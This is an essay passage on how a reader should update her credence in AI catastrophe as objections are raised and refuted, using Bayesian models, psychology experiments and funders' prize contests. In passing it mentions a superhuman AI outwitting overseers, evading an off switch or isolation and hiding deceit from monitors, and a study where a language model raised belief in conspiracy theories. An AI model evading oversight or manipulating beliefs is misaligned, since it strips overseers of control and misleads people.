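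A reader should find out how the sceptic answered a refutation before she gives it much weight, because its persuasiveness is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that a language model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it.

### Objections heard for the first time

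So far the reader knew the objection in advance. Suppose instead that she had never thought of it, and that her credence in catastrophe was 15 per cent. When a sceptic raises the objection, she gives it a 30 per cent chance of being sound and lowers her credence to 11.1 per cent. A refutation she is certain of returns her credence to 15 per cent, as Pollock's account of reinstatement implies. A fallible refutation raises it only to 12.5 per cent, so her credence is lower than before the conversation, even though the believer seemed to win.

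People's confidence follows a similar pattern. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, asked 20 people in Dubai to rate simple conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). One was that Alex's car will halt, because its battery is not working. Average confidence across six such arguments was 5.9. It fell to 4.0 when people also read an objection (such as that Alex got a new battery today) and recovered only to 5.2 when they read a refutation as well (such as that the garage was closed today).

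Rahwan and colleagues suggested that one objection may bring to mind others that nobody has answered. Their check on the materials points to a simpler explanation, which is that the refutations were only partly convincing. They asked a separate group of 18 people how far they believed the objections, and the refutations lowered that belief only from 5.1 to 4.1, about the middle of the scale. For example, Alex could still fit a battery at home when the garage is closed. People who still think an objection may well be sound are right not to return fully to their original confidence.

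Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 103 people and found a smaller shortfall, from 5.61 to 5.21. People who read all three arguments at once gave similar final ratings, so the shortfall probably isn't due to the surprise of meeting an objection halfway through. The researchers also warned that how people argue does not settle how they should argue. Here the formula gives a separate reason for some shortfall, though not for its exact size.

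A reader may also have allowed for objections she has not yet heard. In *Deliberation and confidence change*, Heinzelmann and Hartmann (2022) imagine somebody who tells a friend, a doctor, that masks reduce the spread of coronavirus, and expects a serious objection. In their model, the speaker's credence is higher if no serious objection comes than if one does, so it should rise when the friend raises nothing serious. For the same reason, Richard's worthless argument about the octopus and cuttlefish counted against his own view, and a weak objection from a well-informed sceptic should raise a reader's credence in catastrophe if she had expected a better one.

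### Counting the same support twice

A believer who answers an objection by repeating the reasons she already had can seem to win the exchange without giving anyone a reason to lower r. In *One Argument Against An Army*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a country, Freedonia, that suspects its neighbour Sylvania of directing meteors at its cities. The accuser notes that the meteors fell near the border, that the Sylvanian stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and that the ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". One doubter points out that Sylvania would lose valuable trade, and another that it has no space programme. Each time, the accuser repeats his three points, concludes that they outweigh the single objection, and becomes more certain.

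An example with invented odds shows how large this error can be. The accuser starts at even odds, and each point in his favour doubles them while each objection halves them. His three points give 8 to 1. The loss of trade should reduce this to 4 to 1, the missing space programme to 2 to 1, and a third objection of the same strength to even odds again. If he instead weighs all three points afresh against each objection, he gets 4 to 1 in his favour every time. Multiplying his original 8 to 1 by these three results gives 512 to 1, because he has counted his own evidence four times and each objection once.

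A believer in AI risk makes this mistake if she answers the objection that progress is slowing by saying that a superhuman system would outwit us. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether progress is slowing, and her credence already took it into account. The same point is a fair answer to someone who expects an off switch to keep us safe, because a system that can outwit people may keep them from using it. She can test a reply by asking whether it would lower r for someone who had never heard the case for catastrophe.

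Fair replies can still overlap. The premise that a superhuman system could outwit its overseers answers people who would switch it off, seal it inside an isolated computer, or watch it for signs of deceit. A reader who accepts the premise in the reply about the off switch should learn almost nothing more from the other two replies, and if the premise is false, all three may fail. If answering critics is as repetitive as Armstrong found it, many refutations overlap in this way.

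Objections can also share a cause. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts sceptical positions into five families, and several doubts may come from one idea, such as that AI is only a tool. Suppose two objections each have a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and if either is sound, the probability of catastrophe falls from 15 to 2 per cent. If the objections are independent, the reader's credence in catastrophe should start at 8.4 per cent. Refuting one conclusively raises it to 11.1 per cent, and refuting the other raises it to 15. If instead both are sound or neither is, her credence should start at 11.1 per cent, the first refutation raises it to 15, and the second adds nothing. A reader who wrongly treats them as independent starts too low and then raises her credence twice, when only the first refutation should change it.

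A believer who needs every one of her refutations to be right is worse off if their errors are independent. If ten replies are each 90 per cent likely to be correct, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On average, one of the ten will be wrong. If all ten depend on a single premise that is 90 per cent likely, and nothing else can go wrong with them, that chance rises to 90 per cent, but she has in effect made one refutation ten times. One mistaken reply is most serious in a conjunctive argument such as Carlsmith's.

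### Whether an answered objection should leave some doubt

Noah Birnbaum thinks people dismiss answered objections too completely. *Against AI As An Existential Risk* (Birnbaum, 2024) collects the best sceptical arguments. When a reader complained that some were bad, Birnbaum replied that even an argument with a solid rebuttal should change people's probabilities, because nobody is certain of their counterarguments. The reader called this technically true, but thought that an argument 99 per cent refuted probably should not be on the list.

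The formula partly supports Birnbaum, because the reader's credence stays below 15 per cent as long as r is above zero. But whether it should be lower than before the exchange depends on whether the objection was new to her. If it was, her credence falls from 15 to 12.5 per cent after a good but fallible reply. If she had already given the objection a 30 per cent chance, the same reply raises her credence from 11.1 to 12.5 per cent. In that case, lowering it because some doubt remains would count the doubt twice, in the sceptic's favour.

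The remaining doubt should often be more than token. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Many flaws never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from two leading journals, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Replies to objections about AI risk often appear in forum posts, with no formal checking.

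Doubt of this size matters most to people whose conclusions are extreme. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent if the objection about engineers fails and at 2 per cent if it holds. If the objection still has a 19 per cent chance of being sound, that person should put the overall chance of catastrophe at only about 80 per cent.

Birnbaum's principle leads to absurd results if every answered objection keeps the same small chance of being sound. A sceptic could write a hundred bad objections, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one was sound would be 63 per cent, and a reader who started at 15 per cent would fall below 7 per cent without having heard a good point. Objections written to fill out a list deserve far less than 1 per cent, and many fail for the same reason. Birnbaum's critic wanted the list to give a credence for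 each argument, but Birnbaum preferred to let readers assign their own, which at least makes them decide how much doubt each objection deserves.

A believer can reduce the remaining doubt, but not by repeating the reply. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay on how the charity evaluator makes decisions, describes people who see no problem with an argument and still give it little weight. Showing them that the argument has no apparent flaw is not enough to change their minds, so the essay recommends making the argument less uncertain. For a refuted objection, that could mean finding a second reply that does not depend on the same premise. Ord and colleagues note that an independent argument shrinks the remaining doubt but never removes it. In the example about engineers, a second independent reply of the same quality would raise the reader's credence from 12.5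 to 13.5 per cent.

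## What it shows when every objection on a list has been refuted

A reader working through a list of objections has much the same problem as someone searching a desk for a lost letter. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a desk with eight drawers. Your assistant puts letters in the desk 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them somewhere else. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing.

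Each drawer began with a 10 per cent chance of holding the letter, so "somewhere else" counts for as much as two drawers. After four empty drawers, four unopened ones remain, and counting "somewhere else" as two more makes six equally likely possibilities. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80 per cent to four in six, or 67 per cent. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 per cent to one in six, or 17 per cent. After seven empty drawers, both chances are one in three.

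The letter stands for a decisive objection to the case for AI catastrophe, one that would defeat the case by itself. The drawers are the objections on a list, and refuting an objection is like finding its drawer empty. The list may be missing sound objections, so the desk also has locked drawers that nobody can search. If there is no decisive objection, the letter is not in the desk.

Let *q* be the reader's credence that exactly one decisive objection exists, and 1 − *q* her credence that none does. Let *s* be the share of *q* that belongs to the *n* objections on the list, divided equally, so that each listed objection has a probability of *qs/n* of being the decisive one. A believer then conclusively refutes *k* of them. This rules out possibilities with a total probability of *qsk/n* and leaves the rest, which had a total probability of 1 − *qsk/n*. The possibility that no decisive objection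 exists is among those left, so its new probability is:

P(no decisive objection | k refuted) = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − qsk/n)

Suppose the reader is 90 per cent sure that the case has a decisive flaw, and the list has ten objections. In the second column below, any such flaw must be on the list (*s* = 1). In the third, it is equally likely to be on the list or missing from it (*s* = 0.5). The last column is for a different model, in which each of the ten objections has an independent 20 per cent chance of being sound and there are no unlisted ones.

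| Objections refuted | No decisive objection, complete list | No decisive objection, half-complete list | No sound objection, ten independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 13% | 33% |
| 8 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
| 9 | 53% | 17% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 18% | 100% |

With a complete list, the first five refutations together add 8 percentage points to credence in catastrophe, and the last one adds 47. Each refutation also makes the remaining objections more credible. The tenth objection had a 9 per cent chance of being decisive at the start, 16 per cent after five refutations and 47 per cent after nine. A believer who answers nine of the ten objections but dismisses the last without answering it has therefore left out the most important refutation.

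If the list is half complete, refuting all ten objections raises the reader's credence in the case only from 10 to 18 per cent. Her credence that there is a decisive objection nobody has listed rises from 45 to 82 per cent, because she still thinks the case is probably flawed and the refutations have ruled out every listed flaw.

In the independent model, refuting one objection leaves each of the others 20 per cent likely to be sound and multiplies the chance that none is sound by 1.25. This model suits objections about unrelated matters, such as whether progress will stall and whether governments will cooperate. The desk model suits a reader who is fairly sure that the case goes wrong somewhere but does not know where. Unlisted objections matter in both models. If there were ten more independent objections that nobody had listed, each also 20 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that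 none of the twenty was sound would start at about 1 per cent and reach only 11 per cent after all ten listed objections were refuted.

The formula also assumes that the believer did not choose objections because she could answer them. If she picks five that she knows she can refute, she will succeed whether or not one of the others is decisive, so her success leaves the chance that there is no decisive objection at 10 per cent. If the list is complete, the chance that each of the five she avoided is decisive doubles to 18 per cent. The same thing happens in the Monty Hall problem, where a host who knows where the prize is opens a door without it. A believer who answers the whole list cannot select objections in this way, unless she also wrote the list.

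### How people misjudge a fruitless search

Falk and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 61 university and high-school students in Massachusetts. Some problems were about the desk, and others were about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. None of the students who were asked for figures got them right. Only 12 students saw both that the overall chance of success falls and that the chance of success at the next step rises.

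The two most common mistakes were about equally frequent. Some students did not change the probability that the letter was in the desk. One said it was 80 per cent, "and that's it!" Others subtracted 10 percentage points for each empty drawer, which gives 70, 40 and 10 per cent after one, four and seven empty drawers. The correct answers are 78, 67 and 33 per cent.

In arguments about AI, a sceptic who thinks that no number of failed objections matters is making the same mistake as the students who stayed at 80 per cent. A reader who subtracts each refuted objection's original probability from the total is like the students who took off 10 points a drawer. With the complete list above, she would subtract 9 points five times and conclude that there was a 55 per cent chance that no decisive objection existed, when the correct figure is 18 per cent.

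Students did much better when they could see where else the letter might be. In a revised version, the letter was certainly in one of ten drawers, two of which were locked. In the first full test of this version, a third of the 54 students answered correctly. In a later test at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 44 per cent of 109 students correctly worked out the chance that the letter was in an unlocked drawer, and 67 per cent the chance that it was in the next drawer. Yet none of these students then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. Readers of a list of objections might therefore benefit from adding a line for "objections not listed here" and giving it a probability before reading any replies, since they are unlikely to remember the possibility of unlisted objections unprompted.

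### From no decisive objection to catastrophe

An argument with no decisive flaw can still have a doubtful conclusion. A reader can find no error in Carlsmith's six premises and still think some of them are only 40 per cent likely. Suppose she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent if there were no decisive objection to the argument, and at 2 per cent if there were one, because a catastrophe could still come about in a way the argument does not describe. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that no decisive objection exists, her credence in catastrophe starts at 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2, or 6.8 per cent. Refuting every objection on a complete list raises it to 50 per cent. If the list is only half complete, refuting everything on it raises her credence to about 11 per cent.

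Mistaken refutations have the same effect as missing objections. Suppose the list is complete, but a believer's replies always look successful against unsound objections and look successful half the time against sound ones. After ten apparent refutations, the chance that there is no decisive objection is again 18 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent. If the list is also only half-complete, those chances fall to 13 and 8 per cent. The chance of catastrophe has then risen only from 6.8 to 8 per cent, even though the believer seemed to win every exchange. A reader who put *s* and the reliability of the replies near 100 per cent would have raised it by more than 40 percentage points after the same debate.

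*s* is hard to estimate for any actual list, but some signs suggest it is well below 1. The most popular reason for doubt in the British poll was on neither Bengio's list nor PauseAI's. Cappelen and colleagues added a fifth survival story after a single critic proposed it. People who find the case for catastrophe unconvincing tend to leave the discussion, so lists may omit their objections.

Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking the fish in one catch, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method could give a rough estimate of how many objections there are, if two groups of critics wrote lists without consulting each other. If each group found 20 objections and 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 20 × 20 ÷ 15, or 27, of which the groups would have found 25. This estimate is probably too low, because both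 groups will find the obvious objections and both may miss the subtle ones. It also doesn't take into account which objections are likely to be decisive. But if only five objections were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, and a believer who had answered one of the lists would still have about 60 left to answer.

### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has come up with another that explains the same data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when they are entitled to. They were thinking of fields such as string theory, where direct tests may be impossible for a long time. By a theory being right they mean that it agrees with all past and future observations, which is less than being true. Their proof needs five assumptions:

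1. If scientists knew how many alternatives there were, their failure to find one would tell them nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is. Difficulty here covers everything else that affects the search, including the scientists' ability and resources.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
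4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
5. The scientists are unsure how many alternatives there are. Of the numbers they think possible, at least one makes both a failed search and the theory's being right more likely than some larger number does.

Write T for the theory being right and F for the failure to find an alternative. The theorem says that, given these assumptions, P(T | F) is greater than P(T). The proof compares every pair of possible numbers of alternatives, *i* and *k*. Let *y* be the probability of each number, *t* the chance that the theory is right given that number, and *f* the chance that the search fails given that number, averaged over the levels of difficulty. Then, summing over all pairs:

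P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

A smaller number of alternatives never lowers *t* or *f*, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption guarantees that at least one term is positive. The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the scientists are not certain that there are infinitely many.

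Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, adapted this to missing arguments, replacing alternatives to a theory with good arguments for a claim. A person is unsure how many such arguments exist. The more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true and the less likely she is to have found none. If she knew the number, she would learn nothing more about the claim from failing to find any. Finding no good argument for the claim should therefore lower her credence in it. If the claim is that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and every argument for it that she has examined has failed, her credence in catastrophe should rise.

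Neither theorem gives the size of the change, and Dawid and colleagues point out that a search for alternatives may also fail because the problem is too hard. Suppose physicists think a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. They give it an 80 per cent chance of being right if it has none and a 10 per cent chance if it has many, so their credence in it is 45 per cent. If alternatives exist, the physicists will miss them 10 per cent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 per cent of the time when it is hard. When they search and find nothing, their credence in the theory should rise to 74 per cent if they know the problem is easy, but only to 47 per cent if they know it is hard. If they thought easy and hard equally likely before the search, it should rise to 57 per cent, and their credence that the problem is hard should rise from 50 to 63 per cent.

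Much of the dispute about AI catastrophe seems to involve objections that are hard to test. An objection about how superhuman systems will behave may be sound even though nobody can demonstrate it yet, since nobody has such a system to examine. Even a long run of such objections failing should therefore have little effect on a reader's credence in catastrophe. Objections about how existing systems behave are easier to check, so a reader learns more when one of them fails.

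The other limit is that the reasoning works in reverse. Someone who has found no good argument that catastrophe will happen can cite the same theorem to lower her credence in it. Eva and Hartmann accept that this restricts the argument severely, because a person who considers the missing arguments on only one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They allow an exception where only one side could be expected to have arguments. The existence of green goblins is such a case, since the only argument against them is the lack of any reason to think they exist. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson thought that the existence of God was another.

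Sceptics sometimes treat AI catastrophe like the goblins, as an extraordinary claim to be presumed false until someone proves it. A believer can reply that "we will safely control machines more capable than ourselves" is also an extraordinary claim. Both sides have offered positive arguments, such as Grace's point that trained systems may acquire roughly human values, so the exception does not obviously apply to either. If a reader has found no good argument on either side, the effect on her credence depends on where she would have expected to find one by now. If she would have expected one about equally on both sides, the two failures cancel out.

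### Criticism of the theorem

Menon (2018) objected in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that a theorem guaranteeing some support may guarantee only a negligible amount. If the physicists in the example started out 99 per cent sure that there were many alternatives, and their failed search doubled the odds of there being none, they would still be about 98 per cent sure that there were many. Menon also rejected Eva and Hartmann's analogy between missing alternatives and missing arguments.

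Menon charged that the support is significant only for people who choose their starting probabilities artificially. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the probabilities required are reasonable in a successful research field. If scientists in a field have often accepted a theory because they found no alternatives, and experiments have then confirmed it, there were probably few alternatives in those cases, and there may be few in the next one. Physicists in the 1980s were confident that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it.

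This defence is not much help to a believer in AI catastrophe, because arguments about superhuman AI have no comparable record of surviving criticism and then proving correct. Dawid and colleagues make a similar point about philosophy. They say the argument can work there in principle, but nobody can measure its strength because philosophical theories have no history of empirical tests.

The second assumption has also drawn attention, since a complicated problem might have more possible solutions. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without it. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists rarely claim that a lack of alternatives makes a theory more likely to be true. They usually say that it is the best available or, with some disappointment, the only one left. Similarly, a believer who has answered every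 objection on a list can say that her case is better than the criticisms people have made so far.

### Weak objections from capable critics

A reader can learn something about unlisted objections from people who would probably know of them. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied a case in which weak evidence for a claim counts against it. They showed 95 students at Cardiff University an application from James, a pupil who wanted to study mathematics. Some of the students then read a reference from his mathematics teacher saying only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, and their ratings of his suitability went down. The same words from a personal tutor, who met James once a term, had no reliable effect.

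Punctuality is not a bad quality in a mathematician. The students marked James down because a teacher who had taught him for two years would have said that he was good at mathematics if he was. If *h* is the claim that James is good at mathematics and *n* is the teacher's silence about it, the silence counts against him when:

P(n | h) < P(n | not h)

Harris and colleagues also asked the students to estimate these probabilities. Four of the students who had read only the weak reference gave estimates that did not satisfy the inequality, and these four did not lower their ratings.

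The same reasoning applies to critics of the case for AI catastrophe. The reader who has seen all ten objections on a half-complete list fail thinks it 18 per cent likely that there is no decisive objection. She shows the list to a leading AI researcher who doubts the risk and asks what is missing. She thinks the researcher has a 40 per cent chance of knowing and mentioning a decisive objection if one exists. If the researcher offers only trivial points, the chance that there is no decisive objection rises to 27 per cent. If she had instead asked a passer-by with a 5 per cent chance of knowing one, it would have risen only to 19 per cent.

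A weak objection suggests that a critic has no better one only if the critic was trying to give the best objection available. A researcher making a quick remark to a journalist may have picked a point the audience would understand, or may not think the subject worth much time. The researcher's stronger objections may also be technical ones that nobody asked about. A bad remark in an interview is therefore weaker evidence of what the critic knows than a bad chapter in a book written to refute the case.

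A third group in the experiment first read that James was clever and good at analysing proofs, and then that he was punctual. The remark about punctuality raised their ratings slightly. In the same way, a critic who has made one strong objection does not weaken their case by adding several weak ones. But a believer who quotes only the weak ones makes it look as if the critic had nothing better to say. Before drawing any conclusion from a weak objection, a reader should check what came before it in the original.

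### Objections that nobody has thought of

Critics cannot raise an objection they have not thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that explained their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists did think of these alternatives. He concluded that present scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, accept that this pattern poses a challenge but argue that its strength and reach vary.

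Mizrahi's *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* extends the argument to philosophy. Bertrand Russell defended a theory of proper names, and decades later Saul Kripke raised serious objections to it. Many philosophers reportedly took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published an objection in 1963. In a 1986 paper, William Alston argued that perceiving God can support beliefs about God. He answered at least seven objections but missed the objection that similar experiences lead some people to believe that God does not exist.

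Mizrahi concludes from cases like these that answering objections provides no support for a claim. On this view, there is always another objection, so refuting one does not make the claim more likely to be true. Similarly, if someone draws balls from an urn containing one red ball and a hundred blue ones, and replaces each blue ball drawn with another, the chance of drawing the red one next stays the same however many blue balls they have drawn.

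The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. In the desk model, being certain that a serious objection exists means setting *q* to 1, and then no number of refutations can change the belief that the case is flawed. But the historical examples show at most that a serious objection probably exists. If that probability is 90 per cent, refuting every objection on a half-complete list still raises the chance that there is no serious objection from 10 to 18 per cent. The examples are also a biased sample, because Mizrahi lists theories that ran into trouble, and a fair estimate would need to include those that did not. Also, not every serious objection in the history of philosophy would count as decisive here.

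The history is more useful as evidence about *s*. Alston's seven replies were one capable person's attempt to anticipate criticism, and they still left out an objection that seems fairly obvious in hindsight. A list of objections that believers write to their own case deserves similar suspicion, however long it is. A list deserves less suspicion if sceptics wrote it, or if it has been public for years without anyone adding much to it.

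*Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci, 2012) reports a talk by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne about people who could have worked on philosophical problems but took up other professions or died young. Ballantyne argued that if a group of them had examined your best argument for some belief, they would very likely have found a reason to give it up. You don't know what that reason is, but the thought that it probably exists should make you less confident.

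Pigliucci's response was "so what?" He argued that nobody can consult these imaginary philosophers, so all one can do is answer the objections that real people raise. That is sensible advice about how to do philosophy, but it does not settle how confident one should be in the results. Ballantyne also discussed the possibility that the imaginary philosophers would cancel each other out, with some finding new objections to the case for AI catastrophe and others finding new replies or new arguments for it. A reader needs some reason to think that one side would gain more from the extra attention.

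The thought experiment suggests asking how many of the people able to find a flaw have looked for one. If only a few hundred people have studied an argument closely, most of them because they found it convincing, the lack of a known decisive objection is weak evidence that none exists. It would be much stronger evidence if thousands of economists, biologists and engineers had studied the argument and stood to gain from refuting it.

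### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders tried to create that incentive. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed largely by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. It estimated a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence, if such AI arrives by 2070. An entry that moved the figure below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent could win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent could win $1.5 million.

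The larger prize was easier to win by lowering the judges' credence than by raising it. By conservation of expected evidence, judges whose credence is 15 per cent can expect at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 75 per cent, since 0.2 × 75 is already 15, but they could consistently expect up to an 88 per cent chance of falling below 3 per cent. The contest therefore rewarded anyone with a decisive objection at least as generously as it rewarded believers, and the fund was in effect betting that few people had one.

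FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended before its December deadline. The fact that nobody collected the $1.5 million offered for a refutation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, ran a smaller contest in 2023 and awarded six entries a total of $225,000. It judged essays by how much they had informed the judges' thinking, rather than by numerical thresholds. One of the two top-prize winners argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon. The other argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's capabilities to suddenly outpace its alignment. Another winner put the chance that AI systems would become deceptive by default at under 1 per cent.

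Most of the winning essays gave reasons to expect less danger or a later date, so people who looked for objections found some that informed readers thought worth paying for. But the judges said that they did not endorse every argument they rewarded, and that they liked some entries for clearly stating conclusions they disagreed with. The results therefore don't show whether any of the six objections is decisive. An organisation that already took the risk seriously also chose the judges, and if they failed to recognise a sound objection, the results would not distinguish it from an unsound one.

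## How people drop out of an argument, and what that does to those who stay

People who hear the start of the case for AI catastrophe and find it weak usually stop there. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts the economist Philip Trammell's account of how this affects a debate. Someone hears a believer's first round of arguments for an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money. How compelling the arguments seem to her depends on their true strength plus a random error, which makes them seem too strong to some people and too weak to others. If they don't seem compelling enough, she leaves. Otherwise she tells the believer what still bothers her, hears a second round in reply, and decides again whether to go on. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim, because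 only those who found the early arguments compelling enough hear the later ones.

Suppose a thousand people start working through the argument, which has five necessary steps, and each person has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each step, regardless of whether they accept the others.

| Step | Hear it | Reject it and leave | Accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
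| 3 | 490 | 147 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 240 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 | 168 |

Only 17 per cent accept the whole case, but 168 of the 240 people who heard all of it, or 70 per cent, are believers. A newcomer who consults only people who know the arguments will find most of them convinced, although the arguments would persuade about one person in six if everybody had to hear them to the end.

Believers will also seem to win almost every exchange, because 70 per cent of people accept whichever step a sceptic rejects. Suppose there are five sceptics, each of whom rejects a different step and accepts the other four. They all reject the conclusion, but if they vote on each step separately, every step passes by four to one. A believer who talks to them separately can truthfully tell each one that the other four think her objection is wrong.

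This can happen whether the conclusion is true or false. If all five steps are true, the 832 people who left were mistaken. If each step has an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the believer is probably right in any single exchange, but there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one step is false.

A newcomer would learn more from the share of all starters who end up convinced. Suppose an argument has five steps, and 80 per cent of people accept each step if the case is sound, and 60 per cent if it isn't. Most of those who reach the last step accept it either way, so she learns nothing from finding that a majority of them are convinced. But 33 per cent of all starters would end up convinced if the case is sound, and only 8 per cent if it isn't. Unfortunately, this share is unknown, because nobody counts the people who read one article about AI risk and never came back.

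People also differ in how readily they accept arguments in general. If half of readers accept each step 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, the average is still 70 per cent. About 31 per cent of readers now accept the whole case, and 95 per cent of those come from the more accepting half. A group formed this way will contain few natural doubters to check its next argument. But the accepting half may understand the subject better. Noosphere89 suggests that in some fields a few exceptionally able people see the truth long before everyone else, and that outsiders can hardly tell such a group from one that is wrong because of a selection effect.

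A weak opening step can even protect the rest of a case from criticism. Noosphere89 quotes a comparison with advance-fee scams, in which an implausible story drives off everyone except the people most likely to pay. If only 20 per cent of the thousand readers accepted the first step, 152 people would leave at one of the other four steps, compared with 532 in the original example. Those four steps would have less than a third as many informed critics. An abrasive writer may get the same benefit, since fewer people read far enough to object, and in both cases the effect can be unintentional.

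In response, a reader called Raemon described holding back for years, aware that clever people can make a false claim convincing, then becoming more worried because critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, didn't seem to address the main points. Trammell's model gives a reason to discount this. In the example, 300 of the 832 sceptics heard only the first step and only 72 heard all five, so most critics will seem to have missed the main points even if they are right to doubt the conclusion. A bad reply is better evidence when it comes from someone who has heard the whole case. Raemon had more recently met critics who did engage with most of the real points, and still found none of them convincing on the size of the risk.

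### Which arguments get written

Somebody who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million is unlikely to spend a career arguing for that view. A neuroscientist who doubts that present methods can produce a mind, or an engineer who thinks progress is slow, will go back to their own work. If a believer asked either of them for reasons before they left, they would probably give ones that believers had already refuted. Either might have produced a much better case after several years of full-time work, so the strongest sceptical case may be one that nobody has written.

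Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity, is an example of an imbalance of effort. More people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded visitor will find that apologists have answers to all the common objections and that most sceptics have never heard those answers. Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God take a lot of study to follow, and more to criticise. This imbalance can arise without conspiracy or bad faith. But long lists of refutations accumulate around true views as well as false ones. Defenders of evolution, which is true, have compiled equally thorough replies to creationists.

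Believers in AI risk can reasonably reply that people have argued about this subject in public for decades. All widespread claims face some selection, and a few more minutes of searching usually corrects for it. Even if believers put in ten times as much work as sceptics, the imbalance matters less once both sides have found most of the available arguments.

The strength of this reply depends on how hard the missing arguments are to find. Suppose each side has 50 good arguments available, and a year's work by one person has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one. After 100 years of work by believers and 10 by sceptics, believers will have found about 50 arguments and sceptics about 20. After ten times as much work on each side, both will have found nearly all of them. But if a year's work has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a given argument, then even after 1,000 years of work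 by believers and 100 by sceptics, believers will have found about 32 and sceptics about 5.

The easy objections to AI risk are therefore probably all in circulation, but some difficult ones may not be. Sceptics may well have spent more total hours on the subject than believers, but much of that time went into newspaper columns and casual arguments, which seldom produce difficult objections. The essay contest in which funders paid for new thinking also brought in objections that informed judges found useful.

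Some arguments for catastrophe are missing too. If someone discovered that a dangerous AI is much easier to build than people think, that would be strong evidence of risk, but publishing it could help somebody build one, so a careful person would keep it private. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, and because anyone can claim to have secret evidence, the possibility deserves little weight.

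The imbalance affects some kinds of evidence more than others. A valid mathematical proof is equally good whoever publishes it. A long chain of plausible steps, in which terms such as "goal" and "power" may shift in meaning, leaves much more room for a flaw that only a determined opponent would find.

### Learning from an advocate

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) uses a coin to show how much the evidential weight of a report depends on how the speaker chose what to include. The coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one, so each head doubles the odds that it favours heads and each tail halves them. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

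If he decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If instead he reports every head and no tails, the same true report means that the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

An advocate may instead name three heads whenever he has at least three. He can do so 99.7 per cent of the time if the coin favours heads and 70 per cent of the time if it favours tails. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so your credence that the coin favours heads should rise from 50 to 59 per cent. It would have risen to 89 per cent if he had fixed the three flips in advance. If he has a hundred flips to choose from, he is practically certain to find three heads either way, so you learn almost nothing.

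Similarly, three examples of AI behaviour, whether alarming or reassuring, are weak evidence if someone picked them from thousands of tests. They are much stronger evidence if the tester chose the tests beforehand and reported every result.

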